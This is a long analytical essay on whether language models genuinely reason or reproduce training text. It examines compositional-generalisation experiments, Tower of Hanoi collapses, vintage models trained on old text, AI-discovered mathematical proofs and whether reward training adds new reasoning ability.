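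The models solved every test problem whose combination of operations had appeared in training, but almost always failed on new combinations. Some models had seen "replace, then move", "move, then replace" and "move twice", but never "replace twice", on which their accuracy was 0.01%. Given ABCD and asked to replace twice, such a model would correctly write NOPQ as the intermediate result. The final answer should be ABCD again, since two shifts of 13 letters go through the whole alphabet. But the models tended to continue as in the most similar combination they knew, here "replace, then move", which would give OPQN.

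Other models were trained only on "replace, then move" and tested on "move, then replace". Their final answers were all correct even though their intermediate results were all wrong. They had applied the operations in the order used in training, and the order of these two operations doesn't affect the final answer.

These failures are good evidence that the models had learned whole combinations instead of two separate operations. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when strings were longer or shorter than in training. The failures appeared across models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning. They call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" beyond the training data.

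They support the general conclusion with a theorem. In simplified form:

expected loss on new problems ≤ loss in training + 2B × Δ + a small term

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training problems and the new ones. The theorem only puts an upper limit on the loss. Once Δ reaches ½, that limit is at least B, so it rules nothing out. Δ is 1 for a combination that never appeared in training, so the theorem allows anything from complete failure to complete success. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the experiments.

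How well models combine operations in new ways depends on the variety of their training problems. A model that sees only three combinations can predict its training texts perfectly by memorising those three, so it gains nothing from learning the operations separately. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of a new combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned it. A frontier model has read an enormous range of combinations, so its training texts may already include the ones that many problems need. Where those texts are as narrow as the ones in this experiment, it could also fail on new combinations.

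### Towers of Hanoi and the limits of output

Researchers can also test models beyond their training texts by making a known puzzle larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Apple, tested reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others. Above a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. Close to that limit, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

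Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had probably seen few examples in training. But River Crossing also offers more choices at each move, so the comparison doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the failure.

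Critics of language models welcomed the paper. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented it as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had scored the models as failing on those puzzles. The team has since restricted River Crossing to five pairs or fewer. This doesn't overturn the main result, because the models were already failing at three pairs.

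Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens, or thought they were. Some stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the list too long. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 or 13 disks, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine, as Lawsen concedes. Shojaee and colleagues add that in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. A wish to save space doesn't explain illegal moves, though it can explain why a list stops early.

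When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models did very well in a small number of trials. This shows that they could produce the method, but it is little evidence that they had worked it out. The short recursive program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so this success is the most likely of any in the dispute to be repeated text.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few moves at a time and then continued from the resulting position. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks. But in River Crossing it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, where one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The model found it much harder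 to move four or five pairs with a boat for three, where no such routine works. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it needs.

### Small errors that add up

Small errors can add up to a sudden collapse in accuracy even when the model still has the right method. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will solve five disks about 73% of the time, eight disks about 8% of the time and ten disks almost never, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models an explicit rule for a ten-disk tower. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the lowest 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the player moves disk 3. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, but the curve fitted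 a gradual build-up of small random errors, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues had already tried to rule out one source of random error by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, and the collapse remained. But this setting can't correct a wrong move that the network ranks first.

More recent work separates knowing the rule from keeping track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write down the position after each move, so a badly chosen move can be distinguished from a badly recorded one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) has the model work out single moves, using the last move and a simple rule. In one sample, the model has just moved disk 1 onto another peg. It then seems to lose track of disk 1, treats the disk underneath as free to move, and finds three legal moves when,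 under the rule, there should be only one. It had read the rule correctly but applied it to the wrong position.

If most of the errors are like this one, the puzzles mostly test bookkeeping. They are also worse at ruling out memorized text than they seem. The first 127 moves of a ten-disk puzzle are the full solution for seven disks, apart from the names of the pegs, so a model could get more than a hundred moves right by reciting the shorter solution. We therefore cannot determine whether the model was following a procedure from either a long run of correct moves or a later collapse.

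Bubeck said in an interview that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, but he gave no figures. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. If he is right, the collapse was not a limit on reasoning models in general, though longer runs of correct moves would still not show how the models produce them. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory found results similar to Apple's, told the magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

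### Planning before writing

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a network from scratch and examined its internals. They used software-generated, school-style problems about quantities that depend on one another. Here is a simpler problem of the same kind: "There are two labs. The school has three more classrooms than labs. Each lab has twice as many stools as there are classrooms. Each classroom has four backpacks. How many backpacks are in the classrooms?" Solving it requires the number of labs (two) and then the number of classrooms (five), but not the number of stools, and the answer is 20 backpacks.

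The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model on such problems, with solutions that calculated only the necessary quantities. There were billions of possible solution structures, far too many for the model to memorise, yet it solved nearly all new problems of the length it had trained on, and many longer ones. It rarely calculated anything it didn't need, so it wasn't working out every quantity until the right one came up.

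To find out how, they trained simple classifiers on the network's internal state, as Andreas had done with his invented encyclopedia. Before the model wrote the first word of a solution, a classifier could identify almost perfectly which quantities were needed. Even before the question appeared, the state contained information about which quantities depended on which, including some that no later step would use. People usually start from the question and work backwards. So the network had learned the task from worked solutions, but none of them described the method it used.

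A classifier shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. The model's mistakes suggest that it does use it. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the classifier had often shown, before the solution began, that the model represented that quantity as necessary.

These results look like the opposite of those of Zhao and colleagues, who also trained small models on artificial problems. Much of the difference is probably due to how varied the problems were. Zhao and colleagues used only three combinations of operations, so a model could succeed by memorising them. Here the problems had billions of possible structures, and a model could predict its training texts well only by working out what depends on what. A frontier model's training texts are hugely varied in school mathematics but not in some other subjects, so the same model may well apply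 procedures in school mathematics and repeat patterns in those subjects.

The experiment by Ye and colleagues can't show which subjects are which, but it does show that learning to predict text can produce a network that selects the steps that the answer depends on. This is a narrow form of selection. Every premise in these problems was true and every training solution was correct, so the model never had to choose between a good argument and a bad one.

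## Whether models reach results that no training text contained

The network trained on invented school problems can't have seen their solutions anywhere, because the researchers' own software generated them. A model trained on real text might have seen a result before, but document dates can sometimes rule this out. If every document in the training data predates a discovery, a model that makes the discovery can't have copied it.

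### Models that stop at 1930 and at 1900

A language model trained only on old documents is called a vintage model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one with 13 billion parameters in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on text from the web, to see how much the training text matters.

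In one test, vintage and modern models of several sizes had to write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. The prompt included a few working programs as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and was scored by pass@100, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

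In the most interesting success, the prompt gave a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copies an example with small random changes could also make this change at least once in 100 attempts. Knowing how many attempts made it would help distinguish the two explanations.

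Levine and colleagues also measured the probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. They converted each probability to bits of surprise (1 in 1,024 is 10 bits) and divided by the length of the text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a rough measure of foresight at best, since descriptions of later events also use later names and vocabulary.

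Later text can leak into the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronisms, but the model still contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would lower the surprise values for events in the 1930s and 1940s, so low values for those decades aren't good evidence of foresight. Post-training added more modern influence, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's responses and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one side of its practice conversations. The base model is therefore better for experiments on discovery.

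Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project has an earlier cutoff and harder questions. Hla trained his model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900, then used rewards to train it to explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists radioactive decay, the radiation from hot bodies and the photoelectric effect, in which faint ultraviolet light can knock electrons out of a piece of zinc but bright red light can't. This is very hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained it in 1905 by treating light as packets of energy.

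GPT-1900 had a lot of help. Hla trained it further on physics texts and then on example answers before training it by reward. The questions also identified which observations the old physics couldn't explain, which physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation at its best training step, and choosing that step slightly inflates the result. The score also depends on how generously the marker reads vague sentences about light and energy, because a prose explanation has no single correct wording. If the reward favours answers that resemble modern physics, it can give the model information about the right answer even when the training data contains no modern text.

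Leakage is a problem here too. According to the card for another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, so he built a separate series of models without it. The version that scored 0.58 seems to come from the standard base, since both cards mention 22 billion tokens.

Neither project tests Felin and Holweg's prediction about Galileo. They predicted that a model would side with the majority when it judged a dispute. The models in these projects had to write programs or explain observations instead. A fair test needs a dispute that was still unresolved at the model's cutoff. Continental drift would suit talkie. Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, most geologists still rejected it in 1930, and they accepted a version of it in the 1960s. A researcher could give the base model the arguments on both sides, without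 names or verdicts, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two conclusions. The surviving literature from before 1633 is probably much too small to train a comparable model for Galileo's own dispute.

If a small model passed such a test, it would cast serious doubt on the prediction, but a failure would be much weaker evidence. The model could fail because it is small or because the old text is of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from pages transcribed by conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions of the same pages. Comparing talkie with its modern twin can help to separate these causes. The two did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy, so the old texts don't seem to have harmed all of talkie's abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911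 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, which would be far harder than changing a plus to a minus.

### How the unit distance proof departs from Erdős's grid

Frontier models have the opposite problem, since they can prove new theorems but outsiders don't know what was in their training data. The unit distance proof is the best documented case, and readers can see fairly precisely where it goes beyond earlier work.

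Erdős started with the points with whole-number coordinates. Two points are √65 apart if their coordinates differ by a and b, where a² + b² = 65. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 neighbours at this distance, counting all the signs and orders. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by 17, another prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, doubles the number of neighbours. But it makes the distance longer, so the grid needs more points.

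| Squared distance, m | Neighbours at that distance | log(neighbours) / log(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 0.66 |
| 65 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 1,105 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 32,045 × 37 = 1,185,665 | 128 | 0.35 |

Ignoring constant factors, the grid needs about m points, so the last column is roughly the amount by which the exponent of n exceeds 1. This amount falls towards zero because each new prime is larger than the last but only doubles the number of neighbours.

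The new proof gets its neighbours from larger number systems, called number fields. In the complex whole numbers, the prime 101 splits into two factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. In a suitable number field it splits into f pairs of factors, where f can be as large as you like. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the number of possible unit steps grows exponentially with f, and no further primes are needed. The number of points grows exponentially with f as well. Suppose that there are cᶠ points and that each has about gᶠ neighbours, with g above 1. The extra exponent is then

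log(gᶠ) / log(cᶠ) = log(g) / log(c)

which doesn't depend on f, so it doesn't shrink as the set of points gets larger. These points belong to a space of many dimensions, and the last step of the construction flattens them onto the plane by keeping just one of their complex coordinates.

But some of the choices don't produce usable numbers, and in most sequences of number fields these losses would outgrow the gains. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies sequences in which they don't. With the primes that Alon and colleagues chose for their example, the extra exponent is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised it to 0.014.

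Most of these ideas were already known. Number theorists had counted numbers of length 1 in fixed number fields, Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce special elements from small primes, and coding theorists had used Golod and Shafarevich's sequences to build point arrangements in high dimensions. Alon and colleagues identify the new ingredient as letting the number field grow without limit for a problem about the plane. Sawin explains why experts would have missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and take more and more points in it, but this gives exactly Erdős's old result for every field, so there seems to be no reason to vary the field. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample, thought of letting the fields grow but found it "a very scary dynamic". In its working text, the model wrote that the enormous degree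 of such fields might be "a source of possible counterexamples".

The details of the original proof are also evidence against copying. It used several primes where one is enough, and a weaker form of an argument that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published in a stronger form. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the working text indicates that the model drew on their papers. If so, it adapted their material, though not in the most efficient way.

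The proof is about as certain to be correct as any recent result in mathematics. That confidence rests on the nine mathematicians and on several teams that have translated the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version of 14,831 lines and another of about 33,000, both of which assume two earlier theorems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions a version of 1.2 million lines, which needed to include a proof of a deep result that the others could assume.

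How the model found the proof is less certain, because outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for most of the account. OpenAI (2026) describes a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. The company says the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

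### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

In a lecture in 2026, Terence Tao complained that companies seldom disclose their failures, costs, the amount of human help or the overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to be more open in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each of five models had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each statement in Lean.

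GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

Erdős posed one of these, the first problem on Bloom's website, in 1931. He wanted sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum and the largest number is as small as possible. Powers of two such as {1, 2, 4, 8} have different sums, but {3, 5, 6, 7} is slightly better because its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets previously known, it was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra's construction gets below any fixed fraction, however small, so the conjecture is false.

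The repeated attempts help show whether Astra's successes were luck. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions to each problem included three different arguments, though they had examined them only briefly. A model that combined techniques at random would be unlikely to find three routes to the same theorem, even with Lean to reject its failures. However, most of the $220,000 spent on all the attempts went to the 63 problems Astra never solved.

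The models had no internet access, but they did have Python, a computer algebra system, Lean itself and 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. They could look up known results and use Lean to find steps that failed, so the test is better evidence that models find new proofs than that they can recognise a good proof unaided. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, assuming that the formal statement matches the original problem. It doesn't check how original the proof is, which Adamczewski and Bloom think mathematicians will need time to judge.

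### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from a fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. This figure is rough because OpenAI published the results it considered significant, and some may be wrong.

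Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Specialists still have to read the prose arguments for the rest. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The article adds that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance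 they contained.

The most informative part of the release is its overlap with Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including many from OpenAI's release. Bloom had chosen these problems in August because they looked hard and important, so OpenAI could not have picked easy ones afterwards to suit its model. The count of 17 includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and regardless of cost, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of two.

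### What nobody can rule out

Developers keep the training data of frontier models secret, so outsiders can't prove that it lacked a particular argument. Perhaps the developers can't either, because a search can miss a paraphrase.

This would be a serious problem for a textbook exercise, but a model could have copied the solution to an open problem only from a text that the specialists had missed. That happened when GPT-5 "solved" ten Erdős problems whose solutions were already in print. It is more likely with obscure problems than with famous ones, and Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about unit distances. Some results would also be hard to overlook because publishing them would make anyone famous. One example is an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a well-known problem about polynomials. Levent Alpöge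 presented it in July 2026 and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it.

It is harder to rule out that a training text contained most of a proof, such as a lemma in an unread thesis. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that mathematicians normally assume an author who doesn't cite earlier work didn't know about it. This assumption fails for a model that is in some sense familiar with everything. So if a model's proof uses an idea from the literature without citing it, the missing citation isn't evidence that the model found the idea independently.

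### New combinations of old steps

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that the models only combined steps that people had already worked out. Adamczewski and Bloom would agree in part, since they say that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. The two shorter Lean versions of the unit distance proof clearly depend on human work, since each assumes two theorems that people proved and would be unsound if either were false.

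But a mathematician who cites those theorems relies on them just as much. The proof's soundness also depends on the steps that join the known results, and some of those steps were in no text that anyone has found. So the claim that the proof's soundness is borrowed is true only of most of its parts, and the same can be said of most papers that mathematicians write.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how much a proof adds by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the list takes k bits, an expert without it might have to try 2ᵏ lists, about a thousand for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is nominally one bit, but it is worth more because hardly anyone thought one existed. A later hint would be to try larger and larger number fields while keeping the primes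 small.

Gowers guesses that the list is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related problem, the number of distinct distances between points, would need a much longer one because it relied on several surprising ideas. He first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He describes all this as speculation and doesn't expect models to remain limited to short lists.

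On this measure, human and machine discoveries differ in degree. Daniel Litt compares the new proof to well-known human ones, such as Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, in which a short, clever argument settled a problem that experts had failed to solve for years. Wood believes that a group of suitable experts told to look for a counterexample would have found one. She may be right, but nobody had assembled such a group in the 80 years since Erdős posed the problem, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious after reading it.

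A clearer difference is that people chose the problems. Litt says that in his own research, finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it. A model that settles an open conjecture has to find some lemmas of its own, but Erdős had already decided which questions were worth asking. None of these tests measured whether a model could choose such questions itself.

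## Whether training by reward creates new reasoning or selects from what was there

If rewards for right answers can teach a model to reason in ways it couldn't before, some of the soundness of its arguments doesn't come from human texts. But if they only make the model use reasoning it was already capable of more often, that weakens the sceptics' view that models only echo human reasoning much less. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly by counting the problems models can solve before and after training.

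### How the training works

The dominant method, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, such as eight, and each gets the usual reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the solution's **advantage**. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

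If two of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The model writes its next solutions with the adjusted weights.

Training by reward doesn't require a human-written solution for the model to copy. What people usually write affects which solutions the model tries, but not how they are rewarded. In the earlier example, a base model gets a problem right 40% of the time and makes the same popular error the other 60%. A low temperature or a vote would favour the error. Under GRPO, the right solution has an advantage of about +1.22 and the error about −0.82, so with enough rounds the right solution should become more likely than the error.

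When a group's eight solutions are all wrong or all right, the model learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the average. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, only about 15% of its groups of eight will contain a right solution. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists an informative success rate among the conditions for this training to work. This condition helps explain why some models improve greatly while others stagnate or get worse.

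The method also needs answers that software can check, such as those in mathematics and competitive programming. Software cannot grade an essay on free will by comparing its conclusion with an answer key.

### Right answers from bad arguments

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right. A program that checked only the answer would reward this method as much as dividing the numerator and denominator by 16.

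There is a real example in Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A competition problem describes a town of 900 people, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of sweets. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three. How many own all four? If X is the answer, then

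900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X

which gives X = 73. A base model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached this equation after two failed attempts. It then added the four numbers in brackets to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so it answered 73. Yue and colleagues print this as an example of a correct chain of thought, and the plan is indeed correct, but two of the steps are false. Training by reward would have made both more likely.

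Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that good reasoning still wins on average. Let α be the chance that a correct chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and p the share of chains that are correct. Then, with σ for the standard deviation of the rewards and a large enough group, the average advantages are

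correct chains: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
flawed chains: −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, training makes correct chains more likely and flawed ones less likely, on average. Suppose 20 of 100 chains are correct, and 18 of those reach the right answer, as do 8 of the 80 flawed chains. The average advantage is about +1.46 for correct chains and −0.36 for flawed ones. But the 8 flawed chains that reach the right answer each get +1.69, the same as a correct chain that does, and they make up almost a third of the rewarded chains.

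The theorem applies only to flawed chains of reasoning as a group. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training will strengthen a particular bad habit if it usually leads to the right answer. If every fraction in the training problems were like 16/64, crossing out the matching digits would always give the right answer and earn a reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the point more generally.

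### Counting what a model can solve

To find out whether training has given a model new abilities, researchers compare its pass@k with that of its base model. If a model solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a base model solves problems A and B with probability 0.02 each. After training by reward it solves A with probability 0.8 but never solves B. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

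| Attempts, k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one good answer. But training didn't enable the model to solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve one that it could before. The base model overtakes the trained one at 35 attempts. Its advantage at 100 attempts is useful in practice only to someone who can recognise the right solution among 100 candidates, an ability the model lacks if the no-choice claim is true.

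Yue and colleagues found this crossing in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
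| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem in one attempt, but it solved slightly fewer of these problems when given 256 attempts. Five other training algorithms gave similar results. Three of these five ended above the base model's 69.1% on the new problems, so the loss of coverage depends on the algorithm, but none of the six gained more than 0.6 points.

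On a competition exam of 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the reasoning the trained model used.

### Lucky guesses and rare ideas

Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once, so a high pass@1024 could come from guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 questions in a set of school problems, and for five of the six questions they could judge on the competition paper. They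 also found the crossing in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

That is good evidence against pure guessing, though the sample of hard competition problems is tiny, and the chain about the town raises doubts about how strictly they read. Their coverage counts are also noisy. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts, and it is given two separate runs of 256 attempts, there is about a 50% chance that it will solve the problem at least once in one run and never in the other.

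Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens of a text, and they found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the same solutions. But the solutions came from only two problems, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. So if training had taught the model one decisive new idea per solution, the perplexity would hardly have risen.

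Constantin Venhoff and others take a similar position to Yue and colleagues. They argue that base models can already reason and that training teaches them when to do it. The chain about the town fits this view. Before any training by reward, the base model calculated a negative number of residents, wrote that there must be an error, and tried again.

### A less common format that wins

The developers of Qwen have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its training data, so outsiders don't know exactly what it was trained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch on public data. The data included three collections of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format: short computer programs, code in a different style, and ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models by reward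 on school mathematics and tracked which format the models' solutions followed.

The smaller models, with 150 million parameters, almost always settled on a single format, usually within the first pass through the problems, when accuracy also rose most. In one run, 62% of solutions were in one format at the start of training and 28% were in another. The model soon used the second of these almost exclusively, even though it was less common at the start, and it was the more accurate of the two.

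But when the researchers doubled the amount of the second format in the original training data, the model settled on that format instead, even though the first was still more accurate and the proportions of the two at the start of reward training were similar to before. Overall accuracy then fell, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of the method. So selection by results usually favored the better format, but the original training data could prevent this.

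The larger models, with a billion parameters, tended to answer in prose, even in a run where it was the least common format at the start. The same training data can therefore lead to different formats in networks of different sizes, perhaps because the larger ones could calculate reliably without writing a program.

Choosing between formats is a crude kind of selection, because a model could learn to write programs for every mathematics problem without evaluating any arguments. But a model whose earlier training data contained only one format also improved with reward, so format choice can't explain all of the improvement. Some of that model's improvement came with trivial changes, such as using one style of quotation marks consistently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of these changes from that of better reasoning.

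Other language models had written the solutions in all three collections. The training therefore amplified model-written text rather than human writing, though those models had themselves learned from people. Many current base models may also have been trained on text written by other models, so finding a piece of reasoning in a base model doesn't show that a person once wrote it.

### Marking the working as well as the answer

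Wen and colleagues think the crossing results mostly from how researchers count successful attempts. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reward, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions for people to read, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to grade each one several times and checked some of the grades by hand.

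When only the answers were graded, the base model caught up with the trained model, as usual. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on two competition exams, from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 exam is better evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on two easier tests, and the training made no difference on a test with many physics problems.

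They also repeated the training themselves and tracked it step by step. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start and kept rising. But even after the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning.

This seems to contradict the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found correct chains behind most of the base model's right answers. But Yue and colleagues looked for at least one correct chain per problem, whereas Wen and colleagues estimated how often correct chains occur. Yue and colleagues also had only six problems to check from the hardest exam. The choice of marker may matter too. The marker had learned by copying a reasoning model's chains of thought, so it might have marked down the base model's shorter and less orderly solutions for their style. For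 a fair check, mathematicians could mark both models' solutions after someone had rewritten them in the same style.

### Problems that the model never gets right

Other researchers replied that the training in such experiments had been too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who trained for longer in their ProRL project, suggested that earlier runs had ended before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new patterns of reasoning emerge but also found some loss in pass@k. Another team reported significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024.

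Even with longer training, a problem provides no signal when none of the model's attempts at it are right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems for which a model most needs new ways of reasoning. Its remedy is a curriculum that prepares the model for problems it can't yet solve.

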